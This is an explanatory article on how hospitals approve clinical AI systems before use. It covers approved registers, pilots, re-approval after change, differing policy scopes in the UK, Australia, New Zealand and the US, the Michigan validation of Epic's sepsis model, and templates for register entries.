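# Hospital approval of AI systems before clinical use: registers, pilots and re-approval after a fundamental change

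## Why hospitals check AI that is already allowed on the market

Hospital approval of AI is the process by which a hospital decides whether its staff may use a particular AI system on patients. These systems include software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays, scores that estimate which inpatients are about to deteriorate, and "AI scribes" that draft the clinical note while doctor and patient talk. Companies sell most of these products legally, and some have clearance from a government regulator. Hospitals and health departments in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States nonetheless publish policies that bar clinicians from using them until someone inside the health service approves them.

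The full rule, called a hospital gate, has three parts. A clinician may use an AI system on patients if the hospital has listed it on its approved register of permitted systems. A system that is not on the register may still run for a limited time, place and purpose if the hospital has given it pilot approval to find out whether to list it. If the system, its purpose or its setting changes so much that the earlier decision no longer covers it (a fundamental change), the hospital must decide again (re-approval). Any other use on patients is forbidden.

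### How published policies word the rule

Adopted policies tend to contain one or two of the three parts. The Kansas Health Institute, a nonprofit policy organisation, comes closest to all three in *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), a model text that hospitals can adapt. Staff may use only tools listed in the hospital's AI Use Register, and the hospital must review a tool before it is "purchased, piloted or deployed". If the use of a tool expands to include patient data, clinical decisions or more automation, the hospital must reclassify it and bring it "into full compliance before continued use". For changes to the software itself, the template relies on the contract, which requires the vendor to notify the hospital before making material changes.

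Among rules in force, Western Australia has the plainest wording on approval before clinical use. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Standard* (2025) tells staff who use AI for clinical purposes to "only use AI systems approved via a relevant clinical governance body", meaning a committee that answers for the safety and quality of care. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* makes this mandatory across the state's public health entities. Victoria has the clearest wording on changes. The Victorian Department of Health's *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) requires an evaluation before a health service implements any AI, and a further review "where material changes or new use cases are identified".

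Individual hospitals base their AI rules on lists. Mercy Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, from New Zealand and last reviewed in July 2026, authorises two products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and an AI scribe called Heidi, and forbids all others unless the hospital approves them. UW Medicine's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Setting* (2025), which governs a large health system in Seattle, sets a permitted scope for each tool on its list. In England, Somerset NHS Foundation Trust's *Approval & Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Mayne, 2025) requires staff, before using any AI software, to record it on the trust's information asset register and get approval from the information governance, cybersecurity and data science teams.

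| Policy | Status | Before use | Trials | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KHI | Template for US hospitals | Review and entry in the register | Same review before a pilot | Full compliance before a wider use continues |
| Victorian Department of Health | State guidance | Minimum evaluation of every system | Evaluation before scaling into routine use | Further review of material changes and new uses |
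| WA Health | Mandatory state standard | Approval via a clinical governance body | Pilot required if the remaining risk is moderate or higher | Suppliers must give notice of new or updated AI features |
| Mercy Hospital | One hospital's policy | Place on a closed list | On request, with non-sensitive data only | No clause on changes to a listed tool |
| UW Medicine | One health system's policy | Listing, or internal review of higher-risk uses | No separate route | Internal review of higher-risk uses outside the listed scope |

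Even a complete, up-to-date register of AI tools does not necessarily restrict their use. New Zealand's public health service keeps a national register to track the implementation and impact of AI tools, according to HiNZ's *My View*, an opinion column from the country's health informatics association. By contrast, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2025 conference abstract, found no explicit framework for medical AI in Hong Kong at that time.

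### The terms

WA Health defines an AI system as a machine that simulates some element of human capability and shows some learning, reasoning or adapting. A program that looks for lung nodules on CT scans is one example. The company that makes the program is the manufacturer, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer.

The manufacturer states what the program is for, which patients it is meant for and who should use it. This statement, called the intended purpose, largely determines whether the law treats the program as a medical device. Australian law, as WA Health summarises it, counts a product as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease or injury, among other purposes. Software that meets this test, or a device that contains such software, is an AI medical device. A general-purpose chatbot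 usually falls outside the definition because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, even though a doctor could type a patient's symptoms into it.

To sell a medical device the manufacturer needs market authorisation, the legal clearance, certification or registration that opens a country's market to it. In Australia a buyer can look for the product on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, and in Great Britain for a UKCA or CE mark. (The national register lists devices that suppliers may sell. The hospital's approved register lists systems that its clinicians may use. The two are easy to mix up.)

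Local validation tests the system on the hospital's own patients, equipment and workflow. Passing once is not enough, because accuracy can change over the years as patients, scanners or clinical habits change, even if the software stays the same. This is called performance drift.

### The argument for a second check

Market authorisation is a single judgement, for a whole market, about a product and its intended purpose. It does not cover how well the nodule program will work on one hospital's CT scanners. The scrutiny also varies by product. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Hospital Medicine* (Carroll, Boodhoo and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must produce more evidence for devices in higher risk classes. Products in the highest class are rigorously assessed, while manufacturers of the lowest-risk products certify their own compliance. Britain's National Institute for Health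 and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on what to use, found too little UK evidence to support using AI for chest X-rays or for lung nodules on CT outside research. A certificate is therefore not proof of benefit to a hospital, a problem that *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) calls the "gap between product authorization and local clinical readiness".

The argument also depends on performance varying from place to place, and there are fairly concrete reasons why it does. Saini and colleagues cite differences in scanner calibration and in how hospitals acquire and label images as causes of clinically significant error. Carroll and colleagues note that a model trained on one demographic group or region may do worse in another, partly because diseases are more common in some places than in others.

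The rarer a disease is among the patients a program checks, the smaller the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a program flags 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 69% of its flags are correct. In a general ward where 20 of every 1,000 are ill, the same program raises 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about 16% are correct. Doctors will probably learn to trust the program in the clinic and ignore it on the ward.

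Workflow also matters because an AI system's output affects patients only through what clinicians do with it. A correct warning that reaches a nurse after the doctor has started treatment is of little use. Staff can also rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies, a tendency known as automation bias. Carroll and colleagues report that only 3 of 9 completed late-phase projects in the NHS Artificial Intelligence Lab programme clearly demonstrated benefits to the NHS. Some of those evaluations measured the wrong outcomes, lacked baseline data or ended too early to detect a benefit, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that a hospital cannot take the benefit for granted.

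Hospitals also encounter AI that no regulator has reviewed, so their own check is the first. This includes self-certified devices and general-purpose generative AI. The latter is probably the bigger case in daily practice, since any member of staff with a phone can use it. Health departments have mostly responded with prohibitions. NSW Health (2024) told staff in New South Wales not to use unregulated generative AI such as ChatGPT for any clinical purpose, and Health New Zealand's *Generative AI and large language models* bars staff from using such tools for clinical decisions or personalised advice to patients. Western Australia's standard extends to free tools, software that a hospital writes for itself, and AI on private devices used for work.

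The hospital is the last organisation able to stop an AI system before it reaches a patient. A regulator can take a product off the market, but it does not decide which wards use it. Clinicians can overrule the system once it is in use, but Saini and colleagues argue that those who govern AI should not assume this power is an adequate safeguard by itself. A doctor can judge an alert on the screen, but a patient whom the system has missed produces no alert, and one doctor sees too few cases to work out how often that happens, so somebody has to count missed cases across the hospital. Leaving the check to individuals also leaves them with the blame. In one of Mayne's worked examples, a member of staff accepts an incorrect AI diagnosis without review and is held liable.

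This argument supports checking whatever varies locally: accuracy on the hospital's own patients, fit with its workflow, and uses that no regulator has considered. It gives a hospital no reason to repeat the regulator's work on the product itself, and WA Health asks buyers only to confirm that a device is on the national register or exempt from it. The argument is also weaker when a product has strong evidence from similar hospitals.

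If fifty hospitals each test the same nodule program, most of the work is duplicated, and patients wait while it is done. The Victorian Department of Health acknowledges this in practice by recommending a quick triage so that low-risk tools avoid a full assessment, and by letting small and rural services share oversight with larger ones. But it also urges caution about adopting AI based on results from other health services without local validation.

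### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

The best-known example is from 2021 and concerns a model that scored hospital inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment is very important. Epic, a US company, supplied the model with its electronic health record, which many large American hospitals use. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it with very little independent testing. The US Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed the model, so the case is not evidence about devices that fail after a regulator has cleared them.

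Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

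The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63.

With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. About one in eight of these involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It did pick out 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but staff would have had to look into a very large number of false alarms to find them. Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may be because Epic defined sepsis using billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The study was also retrospective and covered only one centre.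 Another hospital, with different patients and a different threshold, could have got a better or worse result, which is why hospitals need to test locally.

These numbers come from an older version of Epic's model, so they don't show how accurate the current product is. In October 2022 Casey Ross reported in the news outlet STAT that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before clinical use. The name is still in use, and KHI lists the Epic Sepsis Model as an example of a predictive tool that a hospital might be running in 2026.

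The overhaul suggests that the third part of the rule is more than a formality. A hospital that had tested and listed the original model would have had evidence about software that Epic had since replaced. And if each hospital trains the new version on its own records, each ends up with a somewhat different model, so no hospital can rely fully on another's validation.

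## Which AI systems need the hospital's permission

A hospital's approval process covers only what its policy counts as AI. Published policies differ considerably on what counts, and some of the differences affect products that few people would think of as an AI purchase, such as a CT scanner.

### Where the policies draw the line

Western Australia has the widest scope. WA Health's policy covers free, home-made, purchased and cloud software, as well as work use on private devices. It applies to every purpose, including research, training and pilots, and the accompanying standard covers a system from design to decommissioning. Outside providers that treat patients under contract have to comply only where the contract explicitly requires it.

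Somerset's policy covers software, whether bought or built in-house, "that utilises AI as its primary or any secondary function", in Mayne's wording. Secondary functions include embedded AI, which is built into a larger product such as a scanner or an electronic health record. North East and North Cumbria ICB's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and approval Policy* (2026) repeats the phrase and treats AI in any clinical system, "including electronic patient records", as a clinical application. (An ICB, or integrated care board, plans and pays for NHS care in a region but does not run the hospitals.) Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (DBTH), an English NHS trust, applies its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) to every department that uses AI "irrespective of their scale or scope", whether the trust bought or built the system.

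Swansea Bay, a Welsh health board, took the opposite approach. Krishnan (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, proposed to cover tools "which drive the clinical care" and can make diagnoses or recommend treatment. The paper excludes devices with an AI function that still need the clinical team to enter information or analyse the results. Read literally, this exempts nearly every tool, since a radiologist is supposed to check what almost any image-reading program finds. Krishnan mentions devices "already" in use, so the exemption may have been meant for existing equipment, but then nobody reviews that equipment. A flow chart from Swansea Bay University Health Board includes a question about whether a new procedure uses AI "in any way", which would cover many of the devices the paper exempts, so clinicians following different documents could reach opposite answers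 about the same device.

Scotland has not yet set out which AI systems need a hospital's permission. *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) was sent to health boards and councils in August 2026, ahead of a full national framework. It encourages every organisation to have a multidisciplinary group that identifies the risks and benefits of AI, but does not define which systems the group should look at.

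### Hard cases

None of the four policies in the table names all of these cases, so several entries are inferred from their general wording. The Swansea Bay column uses the literal reading of Krishnan's exclusion.

| Case | WA Health | Somerset (Mayne) | Swansea Bay (Krishnan) | DBTH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI image reconstruction in a scanner | Covered | Covered | Left out | Covered |
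| Machine-learning risk score in the health record | Covered | Covered | Left out | Covered |
| Rule-based early-warning score | Covered if the risk is elevated | Left out | Left out | Probably left out |
| Scribe that only transcribes | Covered | Covered | Left out | Covered |
| Scribe that summarises | Covered | Covered | Left out | Covered |
| General chatbot on a clinician's own phone | Covered | Forbidden for work tasks | Unclear | Forbidden for work |
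| Model written by the hospital's data team | Covered | Covered | Only if it drives care | Covered |

**Image reconstruction.** CT and MRI scanners record signals, and software turns the signals into pictures. *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors* reports that major manufacturers now sell scanners that do this with deep learning, which allows less radiation in CT and shorter scans in MRI. Deep learning software can also add false structures or suppress subtle real ones. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says this risk is highest at ultra-low radiation doses and warns that a cleaner-looking image may still have lost a small lesion. For MRI, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* says the risk grows when the scanner collects less data to save time, although it advises similar caution with older methods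 of speeding up scans.

Swansea Bay's exclusion works worst for software that alters an image before the radiologist sees it. The radiologist does analyse the result, but cannot see a tumour that the software has removed.

Hospitals often receive AI risk scores with their health record system, without buying them separately. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals for 2025. About 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illness. Among hospitals with any predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplied their health record. Epic's sepsis model reached Michigan Medicine this way and performed poorly there. A policy that exempts tools whose output a doctor interprets would have exempted this model.

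A **rule-based early-warning score** adds up points for an abnormal pulse, breathing rate and so on, and prompts staff to call a doctor when the total reaches a set level. Mayne defines AI as software that uses machine learning, deep learning, robotics or neural networks, so a score with fixed rules falls outside its definition. DBTH's policy separates AI from office automation that follows rules, which suggests that it would exclude the score too. WA Health is inconsistent. It defines an AI system in its policy as one that works "without explicit programming", but in its standard it counts logic-based "symbolic AI" and asks health services to treat other automated decision systems with an elevated risk in the same way.

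If a score misses a patient's deterioration because of a faulty threshold, the harm is the same whether a committee set the threshold or an algorithm learned it from data. In England, a score left out of the hospital's AI policy still gets some scrutiny, because a separate safety standard, DCB0160, covers the clinical risks of health IT systems generally.

In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, decided that an AI scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for the clinician to review, but is one if it also suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). Mayne had expected summarising scribes to be devices, so that part of Somerset's policy is now out of date.

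In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objected that a summarising scribe does more than take notes, because it selects what is important enough to keep. The college calls such tools "inference machines", which seems to describe the risk correctly. A full transcript will usually preserve a patient's passing remark about chest pain, but a summary may drop it, and the next doctor probably reads only the summary.

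Hospitals therefore have good reason to cover both kinds of scribe and to examine the summarising kind more closely. The regulator's decision leaves that work to them. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and MHRA hold NHS organisations responsible for safe deployment and expect them to understand what their product can do beyond transcription and summary. McLaughlin and colleagues also ask for robust local assurance.

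**A chatbot on a clinician's phone.** The hospital has not bought this chatbot, so its policies need to cover staff conduct as well as products. Mayne bars staff from using a personal device to get round its list of approved generative tools, and advises them not to use Google's AI search summaries. DBTH restricts public chatbots to non-clinical work on the trust's own devices. Western Australia's standard lets staff use AI for clinical purposes only if its makers designed it for that purpose and trained it on suitable clinical data, which a general chatbot would struggle to satisfy. Swansea Bay's process starts with an application to deploy a tool, but a doctor typing symptoms into a phone is unlikely to submit one. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose, the hospital may never learn where the error came from.

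**A home-made model.** With no outside manufacturer, the hospital's review may be the only independent look the model gets before it affects patients. This is a common case in the United States, where 55% of the hospitals with predictive AI told Richwine and colleagues that they had developed some of it themselves. (The researchers suspect that much self-developed AI is really a commercial model that the hospital has modified.)

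In Somerset, the data science team is one of three teams that must approve any AI software, and the trust's data scientists also build models. The ethics committee provides a second opinion only on AI medical devices, which it must also approve for clinical use. An in-house model that is not a medical device could therefore reach a ward without this second opinion and with its builders among its approvers.

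### Defining AI by technique or by function

Most of these disagreements come from two ways of defining AI. Somerset mainly defines it by how the software works, and counts anything that uses machine learning or a related technique, while Swansea Bay defines it by how the software affects a patient's care.

The technical test is practical because a supplier can answer it before the sale, without predicting how clinicians will behave. It also covers software whose errors depend on its training data and are hard to foresee by reading the code. It covers image reconstruction too, even if nobody in radiology thinks of that as a decision.

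But the technique a system uses is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Suppose two hospitals use the same table of points to predict deterioration. One hospital's statisticians derived the points from past patients by regression, which Mayne lists among the methods of machine learning, while a panel of doctors chose the points at the other. Only the first table is AI under Somerset's definition, although a nurse would act on both in the same way. Richwine and colleagues' survey avoided this inconsistency by counting predictive models as AI whether or not they used machine learning. A definition based on technique also covers a lot of harmless software, and WA Health warns that many older automation products are now claimed to contain AI, which "may or may not be true".

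A test based on function focuses on the software that can hurt people, but somebody has to say what the function is. MHRA relies largely on the manufacturer's claims. Its worked examples include two scribes with identical functions, only one of which is a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians complains that similar products could face different rules depending on their marketing. A hospital that copied MHRA's test would be choosing which systems to examine based on suppliers' sales material.

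Asking clinicians instead is not much safer, because they may sincerely believe that they make every decision themselves even when the score on the screen sways them. An assessment should find out, among other things, how much the score influences them, so that influence is a bad test of whether an assessment is needed. The problem is worse for AI that can do many things. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* contrasts such systems with traditional devices, whose purpose is stable and fairly narrow.

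The objection to the functional test is the more serious one when a hospital is deciding which products to examine at all. If the hospital wrongly judges a product harmless, nobody examines it again, whereas an over-broad technical test mostly adds extra entries to a register. The sensible arrangement is probably to register software according to the technique it uses, add rule-based systems that could do serious harm, and then use function to decide how much scrutiny each entry needs. Function should here mean what the hospital's staff will do with the output, even if the supplier describes the product differently. Western Australia comes closest to this arrangement. Someone still has to judge which rule-based systems carry an elevated risk, but that is much less work than judging the influence of every program in the hospital.

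### Finding the AI a hospital already owns

A hospital's policy can cover embedded AI even when the hospital doesn't know where that AI is. In July 2025 someone asked DBTH how many AI systems it had and how each one worked. DBTH's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025) refused on grounds of cost, estimating that a full answer would take far more than 18 hours of staff time. The trust said it had no single repository of this information, and many of the people who ran the systems "may not classify or record their systems as 'AI'". In the autumn a second requester asked for a list of AI tools in use or on trial. DBTH's second reply, under the same title (2025), named one tool, Microsoft's Copilot.

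Other health services gave very different answers. ELHT, the East Lancashire hospital trust, named four products, including a scribe from its health-record supplier that it planned to trial. *Freedom of Information* (2026), from NHS Lothian, the health board for Edinburgh and its surroundings, reported 37 deployed systems but attached a spreadsheet listing 36. These organisations differ in size and in how much AI they use, but a range from one to 37 must partly reflect differences in what they counted. *Accident and Emergency Departments* (Ahmed, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, acknowledged that the government did not know how many AI triage or patient-flow tools emergency departments had.

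NHS Lothian made a serious attempt to list its AI systems. Only six of the 36 entries are fully operational services, and ten are marked as abandoned, so "37 deployed" is misleading. Two of the six are office software, for fleet management and carbon accounting. Of the four clinical systems, three are parts of larger products: a tool that outlines structures on dental scans within implant-planning software, a module that recognises MRSA colonies by colour on an automated laboratory line, and a video reader in a capsule-endoscopy package. Someone who searched the purchase records for "AI" could easily have missed all three. The board did not know when its systems had first gone into use or how anyone had validated them on local patients. The list has no image-reconstruction software and no deterioration score from a health-record supplier. NHS Lothian may have neither, or its search may have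 missed them.

The easiest time to find embedded AI is before purchase, when the supplier wants the contract. DBTH's 2026 policy requires the finance, procurement and digital teams to tell the information governance team about any request for AI software. This works only if they recognise that the request involves AI, so the hospital has to ask the supplier of every scanner, analyser and record system whether the product contains any. WA Health requires contracts for IT and medical technology to make the vendor declare the nature of any AI in its products and let the customer opt out of AI features. North East and North Cumbria ICB also requires that users can turn the AI function off. That condition would be awkward for a product that cannot work without its AI, but when the AI is an embedded function, it lets the hospital buy a scanner without having to use its AI.

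Mayne also asks suppliers to disclose any third-party products inside their systems. This is useful for tools like NHS Lothian's dental tool, where one company supplies the AI and another sells the planning software that contains it.

None of this covers equipment that the hospital bought years ago under contracts without such clauses. To find AI in that equipment, someone has to go through the existing inventories of medical devices and software. Given DBTH's experience, asking each department "do you use AI?" will miss many systems. It is better to ask whether a product produces a score, a flag, a draft or a processed image, and then ask its supplier how. The supplier may use the term "AI" loosely or have an interest in avoiding it, so its answer is not conclusive evidence, but it gives the hospital a written statement to hold the company to.

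The inventory also goes out of date as suppliers add AI features through updates. Somerset makes the owner of each system review its entry every year, and its data science team audits the register and reports quarterly.

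## What a listing on the approved register permits

A listing on the approved register lets clinicians use one AI system in the way its entry describes. It does not oblige them to follow the system's output, and it does not cover the company's other products. Hospitals and regulators also keep other lists called registers, but none of these gives clinicians permission to use a system.

### Four kinds of register

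| Register | What an entry means | What a missing entry means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | The hospital knows that the system is in use | The system is not in use, or nobody has noticed it |
| Approved register | Clinicians may use the system on the stated conditions | Clinicians may not use the system |
| Regulator's database | The manufacturer may sell the system as a medical device | The system is not a registered device, or the search missed it |
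| Public register | The hospital has told patients about the system | The hospital has not told patients about it |

Staff may use an AI system only if it is on the approved register. In the Kansas Health Institute's template, this rule appears above the register. An inventory can't be used to decide which systems are permitted, because it also has to include those that staff are using without approval.

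A regulator's database is a poor guide even to what is on the market. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 20 such databases as of May 2025 and found that most did not mark which devices contain AI. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a separate list of AI devices, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear. Britain's public database does not disclose device names, so a hospital can search it only by manufacturer and type of device. Professional bodies have filled part of the gap. The Royal College of Radiologists, for example, runs a searchable registry of AI radiology products that shows where in the UK they are deployed. A hospital can use it to find others to ask about a product, but a listing there does not give the hospital's own staff permission to use the product.

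Public registers are for patients. Somerset's policy requires the trust to disclose all its AI models on its website, with a plain description of how each works, its accuracy, and a contact for concerns. East Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust (2025) confirmed that it held a list of its AI systems but refused to release it, citing recent cyber-attacks on NHS hospitals. The worry is reasonable, but it applies mostly to technical details. A trust could probably publish what each tool does and how accurate it is while withholding version numbers and system connections.

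An approved register also fails if the hospital has no inventory of the systems in use. If the register lists 12 systems and staff are using those 12 and eight more, every entry is correct but the ban on unlisted systems isn't working. The hospital can find this out only by comparing the register with what is running. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), a guide to filling in the template, therefore tells hospitals to take an inventory before the policy starts and to review the register every quarter. It warns that a stale register "creates a false sense of control".

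The guide also has hospitals enter "all active tools" in the register within three months. A hospital rushing to meet that deadline could easily approve every tool it already has. The guide does suggest requiring a retrospective validation review for diagnostic tools that have not had one. It is safer to list existing systems in the inventory first, marked as not yet approved, and move each one to the approved register only after someone has assessed it.

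### How complete hospital inventories are

Most of the public evidence comes from replies to freedom-of-information requests in the UK. These replies suggest that many inventories have gaps, but none comes with an independent count to check it against.

DBTH's answers are hard to reconcile. In August 2024 it named one clinical AI system, Annalise AI, which had been live as a pilot for four weeks. In September 2025 it named only Copilot. The trust may have ended the Annalise pilot, or the person who answered may not have known about it. A register that kept dated entries for finished and rejected systems would have shown whether the pilot had ended.

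The reply in Swansea Bay University Health Board's *Freedom of Information request* is more informative than DBTH's, partly because it gives dates. The requester asked about any system since January 2023 that used algorithms or automated decision-making to influence diagnosis, triage or treatment, and gave radiology tools and risk scores as examples. The board listed three systems, all of which outline areas on scans for planning radiotherapy. One had been in use since December 2023, another had run from December 2024 to August 2025, and the third was due to start in early 2026. But the question was broad enough to cover even a simple rule-based score, so it is hard to believe that only radiotherapy had anything to report. The list most likely shows what one department knew about its own software.

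ELHT does keep a central record. A requester asked whether it had a register of its AI algorithms and of when they "were certified for use". ELHT replied that its systems asset register highlights any system with an AI element, but it did not address certification. A hospital can therefore have an inventory of the AI systems it runs without having a list of those it has approved.

Mersey and West Lancashire Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust received the same questionnaire that DBTH had refused on grounds of cost, and answered the opening questions by attaching a summary list, so at least some trusts can produce one. Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital's *Use and development of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2025) lists four systems deployed and four in development, all in radiology. As with Swansea Bay, a list that covers only one department may mean that the others have no AI or that nobody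 asked them.

Some AI also reaches hospitals that did not buy it. When asked about contracts, Mersey and West Lancashire Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust said that its live AI had come through regional NHS programmes, typically paid for by the AI Diagnostic Fund, and that it did not hold the details locally. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Clinical AI* (2024) names one system, a stroke tool "rolled out to us from Birmingham", where another trust assesses patients for the removal of blood clots. A hospital that searched only its own purchase orders would miss these systems. A hospital receiving the stroke tool would also have to decide whether Birmingham's checks were enough for its own scanners and staff.

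These replies are weak evidence in some ways. The questions differed, the sample is a few hospitals that happened to publish their answers, and the staff who reply to such requests may not know the systems. The replies show what a hospital can find out about itself with a modest amount of work. That is close to what an approved register needs, because whoever enforces it must be able to find the unlisted systems too.

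### What exactly the hospital approves

UW Medicine's policy sets out when "a proposed use of AI" needs review, and the use is a better unit to review than the product. In Somerset, staff may use Copilot to help draft a generic care plan that a clinician will adapt, but not to write a plan for a particular patient or to decide whether someone is ready to go home. The software is the same in each case, so a nurse could not tell which uses were allowed from a register entry that just read "Copilot: approved".

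An approval should name the product, version, purpose, site and user group. The version matters because the evidence comes from testing a particular version. Ong and colleagues found that manufacturers sometimes rename devices after a study and before sale, and that even when researchers trace the right product, they may struggle to tell how far results from an earlier model apply to the current one. The site matters because patients and equipment differ between sites. The Kansas Health Institute's register has a column for whether anyone has validated the tool on rural or low-volume populations, because developers train and test many tools mainly on data from large urban health systems.

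A tool that is safe with an experienced reader may not be safe with a beginner. The Kansas guide advises that a trainee should be able to interpret a basic chest X-ray unaided before relying on AI for it. A high-risk tool must be listed, but each member of staff also needs training and written authorisation from the chief medical officer or a deputy before using it.

Precise entries also protect staff. Under Somerset's policy, if an outside company's AI causes harm, the company may be liable if staff followed its recommendations and the trust's rules, and the user may be liable if they did not. A court might decide otherwise, but clinicians who can't tell from the register which uses are approved can't tell when they might be liable.

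### What Somerset requires before a listing

According to Mayne, every AI product at Somerset, including web-based ones, needs an entry on the information asset register and approval from the information governance, cybersecurity and data science teams. Each product must also have a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data the system uses. A new system that uses personal data also needs approval from the data protection officer, the IT security lead and the senior manager responsible for information risk. The data science team reviews a separate AI checklist for each product.

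None of the three teams is clinical. Clinical risk is covered by DCB0160, the safety standard for health IT, which requires the owner of a system that could harm patients to identify the hazards and reduce them for as long as the system is in use. The trust's AI ethics committee, which approves AI medical devices, must also review any new kind of use before procurement begins, and it can refuse a system outright.

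Suppliers must give assurance that they have tested the product for bias on every characteristic protected by equality law, such as age, sex and race. Where applicable, they must also have trained it on data that represent Somerset's population. Clinical tools must be tested on a wide range of patients, so software that analyses skin images should be tested on the full range of skin types. Any model used for decisions must be available 99% of the time, which allows more than three days of downtime a year. Users must be told clearly when a tool is for decision support, and a line in the terms of service is not enough.

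The policy does not require a test on the trust's own patients and equipment, and it sets no minimum accuracy. This is a serious gap, since representative training data do not show that a program works with the hospital's X-ray machines. The Kansas Health Institute's template goes somewhat further. The chief medical officer must write a validation review before a diagnostic tool goes live, and a hospital can require the review to include the results of any local testing. The guide strongly recommends such testing but acknowledges that many small rural hospitals can't afford their own studies. They should at least ask the vendor whether anyone has tested the tool in a comparable setting, and record the answer even if it is no.

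Staff in Somerset do not need to work through all this paperwork. They can look up a list of pre-approved software on the trust's intranet, and for AI scribes they may use only the approved supplier. Under the policy, staff who want a generative AI tool should check the information asset register to see what is available. That could mislead them if the register includes systems still waiting for approval.

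The conditions become much longer when the AI is to act without a clinician's check. Somerset otherwise allows AI only as support for a clinician's decision. To go beyond that, or to use any device that the trust's risk matrix rates "very high", the system has to meet 16 conditions. They include:

- approval by the ethics committee and a review by the clinical safety team
- certification in the highest risk class for medical devices
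- a supplier that accepts legal responsibility for misdiagnosis and other harm, with the money or insurance to pay
- a named clinical safety officer at the trust and another at the supplier
- leaflets so that patients can give informed consent
- a plan for returning to the old way of working if the system stops
- contract terms that keep critical systems accessible if the supplier goes out of business
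- security testing, regular audits and a risk assessment of the supply chain

The condition on legal responsibility is probably the hardest for a supplier to accept. With ordinary tools, the policy can hold a clinician liable for failing to check the output. When a system works without a clinician checking its output, Somerset holds the supplier responsible for the result instead. Many of the other conditions cover what happens after the software or the supplier fails. No condition directly requires evidence that the system is at least as accurate as the clinician it replaces, so the trust relies on the device certificate for that.

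### What an entry should record

Two published register templates show what hospitals might record. The Kansas Health Institute's main register has ten columns, and the register in *AI healthcare governance framework*, a set of templates for health services, has 22 fields.

| Field | Kansas Health Institute | *AI healthcare governance framework* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Oversight owner | Team that proposed the tool |
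| Version | None | Version number |
| Purpose | Purpose | Primary use case |
| Site | None | None |
| Permitted users | None | None |
| Evidence | Rural validation; whether limitations are documented | Link to the review checklist and validation reports |
| Conditions | None in the main register | Conditions of approval; type of human oversight |
| Monitoring | None in the main register | Whether a plan is needed, start date, last performance review |
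| Review date | Last review only | Last and next review |
| Status | No column, though staff must mark retired tools | Pending, in use, under review, decommissioned or rejected |

Neither template has a field for the site or the permitted users, which are the first things a clinician on a ward would need to know. The Kansas register also records a tool's known limitations only as "Y/N", so an auditor can tell that a document exists, but a doctor can't tell what the limitations are. The longer template has better fields for following a system over time, but its status field makes the hospital choose between in use and pending review, even though a tool can be both. Separate fields for "approved?" and "in use?" would solve this and make unapproved tools easy to find.

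The framework suggests that hospitals review high-risk tools 3, 6 and 12 months after they go live and then every year. It suggests reviewing moderate-risk tools at 6 and 12 months and then every two years, and low-risk tools once within the first year. Without fixed dates, a tool that causes no obvious trouble can stay on the register for years unreviewed.

The sample below fills in a complete entry. The hospital, the product, the company and all the figures are invented.

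| Field | Invented entry: fracture detection at Northfield Hospital |
| --- | --- |
| Approval | Approved with conditions on 2 November 2026 |
| Status | In use |
| Product and version | FractureLamp 3.2, stand-alone software from Lamp Imaging |
| Owner | Consultant radiologist for emergency imaging |
| Market authorisation | UKCA mark, checked in October 2026 |
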